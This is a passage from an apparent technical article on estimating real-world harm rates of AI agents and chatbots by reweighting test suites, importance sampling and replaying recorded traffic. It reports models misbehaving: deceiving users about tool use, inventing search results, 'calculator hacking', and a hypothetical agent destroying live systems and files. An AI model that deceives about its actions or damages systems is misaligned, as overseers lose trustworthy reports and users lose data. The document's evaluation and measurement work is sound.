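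OpenAI uses a cruder correction in one of its tests. The test measures whether harmful stereotypes appear more often in a model's answers to users with typically male names or to users with typically female names. It has more than 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o-mini, an older model, often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI describes them as ten times as difficult as normal traffic and divides the result by 10. GPT-5.5's published score of 0.0112 therefore corresponds to a measured difference of 0.112.

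Dividing by 10 is better than letting readers mistake 0.112 for the bias in everyday use. But OpenAI applies the same divisor to every model, so the correction cannot change how the models rank. It is right for a model only if that model's bias is ten times as high on these prompts as in normal use. The prompts that are hard for GPT-5.5 may differ from those that are hard for GPT-4o-mini, and for other kinds of unsafe reply, the ratio between difficult prompts and real traffic has changed several-fold from one model to the next. A stratified estimate would not need a single divisor, but it would require OpenAI to sort real requests by type.

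### Severity and volume

To give a destroyed customer database more weight than a misdirected email, the company can multiply each group's contribution by the average loss when harm occurs:

expected loss per task = sum over all groups of (prevalence × harm rate × average loss per harm)

An evaluator can also multiply the reweighted failure rate by the number of tasks to estimate how many failures to expect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this for chatbots, multiplying the probability of failure by the number of queries. The same paper shows that broader definitions of failure changed how the models compared.

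With invented losses in hours of work, agent A's figures per million tasks are:

| Kind of task | Harms | Hours lost per harm | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone copies | 600 | 40 | 24,000 |
| Lookalikes | 1,125 | 4 | 4,500 |
| Live systems | 225 | 2,000 | 450,000 |
| Hazard-free | 1,980 | 10 | 19,800 |
| Total | 3,930 | | 498,300 |

Live systems account for 6% of the harms but 90% of the loss. Halving agent A's harm rate on lookalikes would prevent about 560 harms and save 2,250 hours, while halving it on live systems would prevent about 110 harms and save 225,000 hours.

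The result depends heavily on the scale. If the company scored severity from 1 to 3, giving live systems a 3, lone copies a 2 and everything else a 1, live systems would make up only 14% of the weighted total. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) used weights of 3, 2 and 1 for errors about life safety, compliance and general matters. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%, and could have changed it by at most about 17%. Such a scale is easy to apply, but it implies that three minor errors are as bad as one that could kill someone.

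Yu and colleagues found a principled reason for the levels in only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish degrees of harm. For their own test of chatbots' replies to teenagers with mental-health problems, they started from an established clinical scale of 0 to 3 and asked experts to convert it into weights. The experts chose 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which makes level 3 ten times as serious as level 1.

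In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of conversations about suicide attempts. Yu and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the total burden of potential harm is about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because about 20 times as many of these conversations take place on ChatGPT. Per conversation, the burden is lower for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 0.34) than for Sonnet (0.5). A public-health agency deciding where to act first needs the total burden, while a parent or school choosing a chatbot needs the burden per conversation.

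An appendix by Yu and colleagues carries the calculation through to money. It estimates what a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users might pay each year for copyright violations:

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on adversarial copyright requests | 0.6% | Benchmark result for GPT-4 Turbo |
| Share of queries that are such requests | 1% | Share of WildChat queries with a known trick for evading safeguards |
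| Share of failures that lead to payment | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 1,000 users with 10 queries a day |
| Loss per case | $31,591 | Typical US court award |

Multiplying the factors gives about 0.4 paid cases a year and a cost of about $14,000, which Yu and colleagues round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They call the estimate an illustration. The 1% covers attempts to evade safeguards for any purpose because they found no figure for copyright alone.

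The loss per case is also too low to use in calculating an expected loss. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, so huge awards have little influence on it. In the same data, an award two standard deviations above that average is $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected cost is about $180,000 a year. Losses from AI agents may be just as uneven, so a company that uses a "typical" loss per harm could underestimate its expected loss many times over.

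Some safety researchers doubt that such multiplication suits AI. Yu and colleagues cite an argument by Dobbe that AI failures arise from interactions between people, software and institutions, rather than from parts that break at random, so multiplying probabilities may give false assurance. They reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use these estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, and then add safety margins. This reply supports using the table for agent A to decide which hazard to fix first, but it gives weaker support for using the total to declare the agent safe.

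### Rare but grave harms

Reweighting can make the worst harms look negligible. Agent A damages a live system in 45% of the tests where it has the opportunity, but after reweighting, the figure is 0.0225% of all tasks, which a busy manager may well ignore.

The small figure is correct as a frequency per task, but the harm looks negligible only if the company ignores volume and severity. Volume matters here as it did for Adams's rare software faults. If the company's staff give agent A 10,000 tasks a year, they should expect about two damaged live systems, and the chance of at least one is about 90%. Damage to live systems is also far ahead of every other problem in the loss table.

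A more serious difficulty is that the estimates are least reliable for the rarest hazards. Almost all of agent A's expected loss depends on a prevalence estimated from two cases. The expected loss from live systems ranges from about 55,000 to 1.6 million hours per million tasks across the 95% confidence interval for that prevalence. The log may contain no cases of even rarer hazards, and an estimated prevalence of zero would remove them from the sum. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on recorded coding work from its own staff, an automated monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It graded 0.01% of cases as 3 and none as 4. If a monitor finds no such case in 10,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million.

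An average can also hide a loss that the company could not survive. If one destroyed database would close the business, saving a few minutes on every other task does not make up for that risk, even if the expected loss is lower.

The company should set a separate limit for grave harms and compare it with the upper confidence bound on the estimated rate. In an invented example from Zhao, a customer-service chatbot passes only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. Its estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so it fails. Suppose the company will accept at most 300 damaged live systems per million tasks. Agent A's estimate is 225. But the log contains only two cases of the hazardous situation, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on its prevalence is about 0.16%. That would mean about 700 damaged systems per million tasks, even if the 45% harm rate were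 exact. Agent A therefore fails, and the company has to label more tasks, reduce the harm rate or keep the agent away from the live servers.

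## Weighting single episodes and choosing which to sample

Reweighting by type gives every episode in a group the same weight. A company can also weight single episodes, and the same mathematics helps it decide which episodes to run. Zhao recommends this for test suites that seek out failures: testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then correct for the difference. The method is *importance sampling*, and each episode's weight is

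weight = probability of the episode in real use ÷ probability of the episode in the test

The company estimates the deployment harm rate by adding up the weights of the harmful episodes and dividing by the total number of episodes. In agent A's suite, each hazardous episode has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 and each hazard-free one has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. With 30 harmful episodes in the first group and an average of 0.2 in the second, the estimate is (30 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1.98) ÷ 200, or 0.498%, which matches the result of the mixture formula.

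The weights also make the estimate sensitive to any harm in a hazard-free episode. A single one would add 0.99 percentage points, while the 30 harms in hazardous episodes add 0.3 in total.

### Why the weights work, and when they fail

Suppose a task makes up a fraction p of real use and a fraction q of the test, and the agent does harm on it with probability h. If each episode is weighted by p ÷ q, the task adds q × (p ÷ q) × h = p × h to the estimate on average. The q cancels, so the task counts as much as it does in real use, however often the designers chose to test it. The sum of p × h over all tasks is the true rate of harm in deployment. Such an estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, although any one test can be far off.

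Weighting cannot make up for tasks that the test leaves out, because the cancellation fails if q is zero. Owen's lecture *Monte Carlo* (2018) states that q must be above zero wherever the task occurs in use and could contribute to the result. A tiny q meets this condition but helps little in a small test. If a dangerous situation has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each test episode, nearly every 200-episode test will miss it and give an estimate that is too low, while the rare test that includes it may give one that is far too high.

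A sampler that adjusts based on its own earlier results can miss a whole class of failures. In one of Owen's examples, the sampler estimated the chance that the larger of two random numbers exceeds a high threshold. Either number could be the large one, but the sampler concentrated on cases where it was always the same one, so its estimate was about half the true value. Designers who keep refining a test suite around one agent's known failures could make the same mistake and end up with dozens of tests for deleted folders and hardly any for misdirected emails.

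### Effective sample size

A few large weights can make a big test nearly worthless. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If all 200 weights are equal, the effective sample size is 200. But if the suite has only one question about a spreadsheet, and such questions make up 30% of the staff's work, that episode gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ (1/200) = 60. If the other 199 episodes share the rest equally, each has a weight of about 0.70, and the effective sample size is 200² ÷ (60² + 199 × 0.70²), or about 11. The estimate would depend mostly on whether the agent happened to do harm on the spreadsheet question.

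Owen gives a worse case, in which he simulated a software project with ten steps of random length to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70 days. To produce more overruns, he made every step four times as long on average, then weighted the results to correct for the change. The 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one run had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four steps that directly determine the finishing date and increased the number of runs to 200,000. This gave a usable estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, with an effective sample size of 7,470.

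That last figure greatly understates how good the second attempt was. Its variance (the square of the typical error) was about 1,200 times smaller than that of ordinary sampling, so the 200,000 runs were as precise as about 240 million ordinary ones. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the problem to the approximations behind the formula. The formula uses only the weights, whatever is being estimated, and its result can never exceed the number of runs. For agent A's suite it gives 102, but the 200 episodes estimate harm as precisely as about 250 random tasks would, because they include more episodes in which harm is likely.

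The formula can also be too optimistic. Elvira and colleagues point out that it cannot detect when an estimate has infinite variance. It uses only the episodes in the test, so a suite that lacks an important situation can still get a high value. A high value is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is sound, though a low value, such as 5 or 11, is a good reason to look for the episode that dominates the result.

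Owen describes a safeguard called a *defensive mixture*, in which a fixed share of the sample comes straight from real use. If one episode in ten is a random real task, no weight can exceed 10, and every real situation has some chance of being sampled. The mixture loses some precision when the original choice of episodes was already very good.

### The hazard share with the smallest error

Suppose the company can afford N episodes and wants the most precise estimate of agent A's deployment harm rate. If it knows the prevalence π, the variance of the estimate is

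variance = A² ÷ (s × N) + B² ÷ ((1 − s) × N)

where A = π × √(h1 × (1 − h1)) and B = (1 − π) × √(h0 × (1 − h0)). The square roots are the standard deviations of a single harm-or-no-harm result in each group. A larger hazard share s shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The variance is smallest when moving one more episode between the groups would make no difference, which happens when A² ÷ s² = B² ÷ (1 − s)². Solving for s gives

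best hazard share = A ÷ (A + B)

This rule is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. For agent A, term A is 0.01 × 0.458 = 0.0046 and term B is 0.99 × 0.0447 = 0.0442, so the best share is about 9%. The table shows the typical error with 2,000 episodes when the true rate is 0.50%.

| Hazard share | Hazardous episodes | Typical error (percentage points) | Part of the variance from hazard-free episodes |
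|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.14 | 48% |
| 5% | 100 | 0.11 | 83% |
| 9% | 180 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 25% | 500 | 0.12 | 97% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.14 | 99% |
| 90% | 1,800 | 0.31 | over 99% |

For this purpose, a half-and-half suite is about as precise as one with the same 1% of hazards as real use. The half-and-half suite has far more hazardous episodes than necessary and too few non-hazardous ones. A one-point error in h1 changes the deployment rate by only 0.01 points, while the same error in h0 changes it by 0.99.

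The best share of hazardous episodes depends heavily on the background rate. It is about 4% for agent B, which does more background harm than agent A. For agent A, it would be 32% if the agent did harm in one hazard-free episode in 10,000. If the company knew that h0 was zero, the quantity B would be zero too, and the company should spend the whole budget on hazardous episodes. h0 could be zero by definition, for example if the company counts only damage to files that its designers planted.

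If a hazardous task costs more to build, the company should divide A by the square root of the cost ratio. When hazardous tasks cost nine times as much, agent A's best share falls to about 3%. Any share from 3% to 25% gives an error within about 7% of the minimum for the same number of episodes, so the exact share isn't critical.

The best share is very different if the company wants to estimate hours lost instead of the number of harms, so a suite that is nearly ideal for one estimate can be badly designed for the other. To estimate hours lost, the company should multiply each group's standard deviation by the loss per harm. With the invented losses from the severity table, it would allocate about half its episodes to live systems, where one accident loses 2,000 hours, and 45% to hazard-free tasks, for a total hazard share of about 55%.

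### Zero harms and small pilots

Neyman's formula requires h1 and h0, the rates the company is trying to measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running a small pilot to estimate how much the results vary, then using those estimates to allocate the rest of the budget.

This procedure can fail badly when harms are rare. In a pilot with 100 hazard-free episodes, agent A will probably do no harm in any of them. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns all the remaining episodes to hazardous tasks, so the company would never measure the background harm. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make this procedure less precise than an equal split.

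An agent that sometimes causes harm can still complete a pilot without causing any. If the true harm rate is h, the chance of n harmless episodes in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when h is about 3 ÷ n. This gives the *rule of three*: after zero harms in n independent episodes, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3 ÷ n. The 3% limit for agent A's 100 hazard-free episodes came from this rule. To bring the limit down to agent A's true rate of 0.2%, the company would need 1,500 harmless episodes in a row, which has only a 5% chance of happening.

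The company can use the upper limit for planning. With h0 set at 3%, the formula gives a hazard share of 2.6%. That h0 is too high for agent A, but at the agent's true rates the error in a 2,000-episode test would rise only from 0.11 to 0.12 points. Alternatively, the company can keep adjusting the allocation as results arrive. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that does this by drawing each group's spread at random from the values that are plausible given the results so far, so a group with no harms yet can still get more episodes.

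### Estimating very rare outputs

Some harms are so rare that even the best allocation of samples yields too few cases to estimate their frequency. Owen calculates that ordinary sampling needs about 100 ÷ ε trials to estimate a probability ε with a typical error of 10%, or about a million trials when the probability is one in 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this number for chatbots in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample answers from an altered copy of a model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both probabilities are available because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give.

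Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 answers sampled from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

A model that looks safe on a single try can still give harmful answers on rare occasions. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. Its most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Harmless-looking paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to other ways of asking for the same thing.

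These weights correct the frequency of a model's outputs to a given prompt, but not the frequency of situations. Applied to agent A, the method could estimate how likely the agent is to delete the only copy in one particular folder, but the company would still have to find out how often its staff have such folders.

The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which customers of commercial models don't have, and it relies on another model to grade answers. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the weights of successive replies, which could be a serious problem for agents because a few runs could decide the whole estimate. If each of 50 steps in a run were 10% less likely under the altered model, the run's weight would be 194. If each were 10% more likely, the weight would be under 0.01.

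*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) deals with rare inputs. It notes that importance sampling will probably estimate zero if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. It instead fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates the chance of the rare output from that. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It warns that one such method can be biased because it treats parts of the model's activity as independent when they may only be uncorrelated. Both papers use a specified distribution of inputs, which a company doesn't have for its staff's work.

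Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small test to deployment. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They then use the ten highest probabilities to fit a line showing how the highest one grows with the number of prompts, and extend it to the number expected in deployment. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for harmful requests were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes for these requests, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

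Jones and colleagues also show that risk can build up without any especially dangerous prompt. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. But their forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and differ only in number. An enriched suite breaks that assumption, so the company would have to correct the mix of tasks before extrapolating to a larger number of prompts.

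### What self-driving researchers have done

Self-driving car testing is the closest precedent for weighting whole situations. Crashes are so rare that ordinary road testing would take hundreds of millions of miles, so researchers simulate traffic that is more dangerous than normal and correct the results for the added danger. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) started with records of how human drivers cut in front of other cars and made the risky cases more common. 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving. A companion study, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016), applied the same approach to one car following another and used importance sampling to "skew back" the results to natural conditions.

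Longer drives are harder to weight because the weights multiply at every step, as they do for agents. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided much of this problem by changing the traffic only occasionally. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to choose those moments. Every tenth of a second, a simulated car can change lane or pick one of 31 accelerations, and driving records supply the natural probability of each choice. The cars follow these probabilities, except that the most critical car is sometimes given a known, higher probability of making a dangerous move. Each choice's natural probability is divided by its test probability, and the weight of the drive is the product of these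 ratios, most of which are exactly 1.

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.32% of drives in the dangerous traffic, about 20,000 times the rate of 0.000016% in natural traffic. After weighting each crash, Feng and colleagues obtained the same rate as in natural traffic, within the precision of the test. The rates for different types of crash also agreed. They needed about 91,000 drives to reach the same precision as 190 million drives in natural traffic. In tests of a real car among simulated traffic on two tracks, they needed 156 and 117 drives instead of an estimated 25 million and 21 million.

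One way of training the simulated cars increased the crash rate during training but led to an underestimate of the natural rate. The "natural" traffic was itself a simulation built from driving records, so if those records don't reflect how people drive, both estimates could agree and still be wrong. The study varied traffic and road layouts, but not the weather.

More recently, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, chose test cases from everyday driving recorded in a very large study, so that the set both resembles real conditions and covers rare, high-risk ones. A company with a log of agent tasks could do something similar.

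### Why agent suites rarely have exact weights

Feng and colleagues could calculate exact weights because they knew the probability of every move in both kinds of traffic. For a task written by hand, neither probability is usable. The designer didn't draw the messy folder from a list of possible folders, and no employee will ever have exactly that folder, so the company has to weight by type instead.

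Weighting by group can work better than weighting individually. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used a small model to choose which questions to give a larger one, so that they could estimate the larger model's score from fewer answers. Weighting questions individually did no better than random sampling. If the small model was confident about a question that was hard for the large one, that question was unlikely to be selected and got a huge weight if it was. Sorting the questions into five groups and weighting by group saved an average of 23% of the budget. Liu and colleagues measured errors on academic and visual questions, though, and harms by agents are usually much rarer.

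Exact weights are possible when a program generates the tasks. In some of *TAP*'s simulated tasks, each of four items independently has a 4% chance of being hazardous. If the real-world chance were 1%, and still independent for each item, an episode with no hazardous items would have a weight of (0.99 ÷ 0.96)⁴ = 1.13, and one with a single hazardous item would have a weight of (0.01 ÷ 0.04) × (0.99 ÷ 0.96)³ = 0.27.

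They are also possible when designers draw tasks from a log with known probabilities. Suppose the company has 100,000 logged tasks and a quick filter marks 2,000 of them as suspicious. It tests agent A on 500 of the suspicious tasks and 1,500 of the other 98,000, choosing at random within each group. Each suspicious task in the test stands for 4 in the log, and each of the others stands for about 65.3. If agent A does harm in 61 of the first group and 4 of the second, the estimate is 61 × 4 + 4 × 65.3, or about 505 harms in 100,000 tasks. The estimate is unbiased even if the filter is inaccurate, because tasks it wrongly passed over can still enter the test. But the 4 harms among unmarked tasks make up more than half of the estimate, and one more or one fewer would change it by about 65.

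Selecting tasks by their results is harder to correct. If designers test candidate tasks and keep only those on which an agent failed, the tasks it handled safely are missing from the sample, and weighting cannot restore them. If they instead keep every failure and a random tenth of the tasks handled safely, they can give each of the latter ten times the weight. A search like AutoElicit's, which rewrites an instruction until harm occurs, has no such simple correction because nobody knows how likely a user is to write the final wording.

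A designer who wants others to be able to weight a suite's results would therefore have to record how each task got into it:

| What to record | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| The log, list or program that each task came from | To define the set of tasks that the estimate covers |
| Each task's probability of selection | To calculate its weight |
| Rejected candidates and the reasons for rejection | To detect selection by result and correct for it where possible |
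| The type of situation, using labels that also fit real tasks | To use group weights when exact ones are unavailable |
| The result of every run, with a task identifier | To apply new weights, and to avoid counting ten runs of one task as ten independent tasks |

Designers can keep most of these records with little effort while they build a suite, but can rarely reconstruct the selection probabilities afterwards. For hand-written tasks, the accurate entry for that probability is "unknown".

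## Replaying recorded traffic to forecast harm rates

A developer that keeps records of real use can test its new model on a random sample of past tasks. Each kind of task then appears in the test about as often as in use, so every episode has a weight of 1, and the share of episodes in which the model does harm directly estimates the deployment harm rate. The developer doesn't have to label hazards, estimate π or measure h1 and h0 separately.

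The company could test agent A this way by replaying 10,000 of its staff's recorded tasks in copies of the original workspaces. It would expect about 50 harmful episodes, and its estimate of the harm rate would usually fall between 0.36% and 0.64%. The tasks already exist, so it would avoid the years of writing tasks that made a random sample impractical. But only about five of the 10,000 tasks would put a live system at risk, so the company would learn little about the hazard that causes most of its losses.

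OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced the company's version of this method, *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues give the technical details.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
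2. Let the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for types of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Settle on a grader for each type of misbehaviour, and count the share of replies that it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

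The method samples individual messages, so its forecasts are rates per turn, and a long conversation is more likely to appear in the sample than a short one.

Using the same graders in steps 4 and 5 keeps the comparison fair, but it can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a type of misbehaviour occurs in 2 of every 100,000 replayed turns and 6 of every 100,000 real ones, and the grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless turns per 100,000 in both. The measured rates are then 12 and 16 per 100,000, so the rate in real traffic appears to be only a third higher than the forecast when it is actually three times as high.

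The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. This could matter for agents. If the old agent had backed up the messy folder two turns earlier, the new agent would start with a safer folder than if it had done the earlier work itself. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

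### The tests on ChatGPT traffic

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 types of behaviour, 11 of which were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

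The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts, which were not complete before the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Before releasing a model, a developer first wants to know which problems will get worse. For nine types of forbidden content, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's difficult prompts across three releases. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content from GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell by a third while the real rate rose by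 two thirds.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model scored zero, so the results gave no direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, so neither was much better than chance. The simulation did better on large changes, which matter most to the developer, but 13 cases are a small sample.

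The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 6.7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates was 0.91.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the truth. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

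### Fitting a line to difficult-prompt scores

A developer could also try to convert the scores it already has. Multiplying a difficult-prompt score by a fixed ratio works badly because the ratio changes from model to model. Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible conversion as a rival to their simulation. For each type of content, they fitted a line to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

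log(production rate) = a × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + b

They then put GPT-5.4's failure rate into the formula to get a forecast. A fixed ratio is the special case in which a = 1. These are the results per 100,000 turns, with GPT-5.2's real rates for comparison:

| Forbidden content | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Line from difficult prompts | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
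| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

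The line came within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate in four of the nine categories, and it was more accurate than the simulation for harassment, violence and self-harm. Its two worst forecasts were for non-violent wrongdoing, where it was 16 times too low, and extremism, where it was at least 30 times too low. GPT-5.4 had failed on none of the difficult prompts in either category. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Williams and colleagues added half a failure to each count, but this adds no information about how often the model fails.

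The error for sexual content has a different cause. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the difficult prompts, and their production rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7. The production rate fell as the failure rate on the prompts rose, so the fitted value of a is about −1, which implies that doubling the test failure rate halves the production rate. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the prompts, so the formula forecast a lower production rate, but the actual rate was the highest yet.

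With only three earlier models, a line with two free parameters can fit almost any chance pattern in the data. A developer with 20 earlier models might do better if the test and the users stayed much the same, but that is unlikely over 20 releases.

### Results of the registered comparisons

Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would forecast better than either the difficult prompts or the assumption that rates would stay the same. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of cases that later occurred. The table shows how often the simulation had the better score at each stage. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

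| Version of the analysis | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Forecasts from 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation had a better average score than GPT-5.2's rates only in the April version, and that advantage could easily be due to chance. In the final version, the simulation scored better in slightly more than half of the categories but had a worse average score.

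The average depends heavily on a few common types of misbehaviour. One is "fabricated facts", in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. GPT-5.2's rate was 267.7 per 100,000 and GPT-5.4's was 322.3, but the simulation forecast 127.2. Without this category, the simulation would have had the better average. The simulation did well on lying about tools, forecasting 198.2 when the rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8, and its average would have been much worse without that success.

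Williams and colleagues note that the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Selecting the large changes favors the simulation, however, because assuming no change is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 in that group. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change that much. Still, assuming no change can never predict an increase, while the simulation would have shown OpenAI that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often.

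The comparison with difficult prompts needs a different caution, because Williams and colleagues found an error in how they had calculated the line's forecasts after seeing the real rates. Correcting it made the line more accurate, so the p-value of 0.006 came from comparing the simulation with a less accurate version of the line. They write that the final result should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual 0.05. Nearly all of the simulation's remaining advantage comes from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. They also corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, which made the simulation's results worse too. There is little sign that they adjusted the analysis to favor their method, but the result needs to be repeated on another release.

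### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest forecast error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

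The simulation was better at discovering this behaviour than at forecasting its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI had no category for it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and detected the behaviour. This is a real advantage of replaying ordinary traffic, because nobody could have written a test for calculator hacking before someone noticed it. But this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

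A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because users bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's traffic with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing that replay with GPT-5.4's results on GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of changed traffic.

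The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. If the environment halves a forecast and the old conversations double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right only by luck. It may then fail at the next release if only one of the errors remains.

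Changed traffic had a smaller effect, which is encouraging, but this result comes from a series of similar chatbots. Users may behave very differently when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as work unattended overnight, and old conversations don't include requests for that. For ordinary drift in traffic, Williams and colleagues recommend sampling from the most recent weeks instead of from a model's whole period of service, which is what they did.

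A forecast can also be too high because it leaves out safeguards outside the model. OpenAI expected the real rates of forbidden content for GPT-5.5 to be lower than its estimates, because the estimates covered the model without its other safeguards. OpenAI described the method as still experimental and said the estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

### Replaying an agent's work

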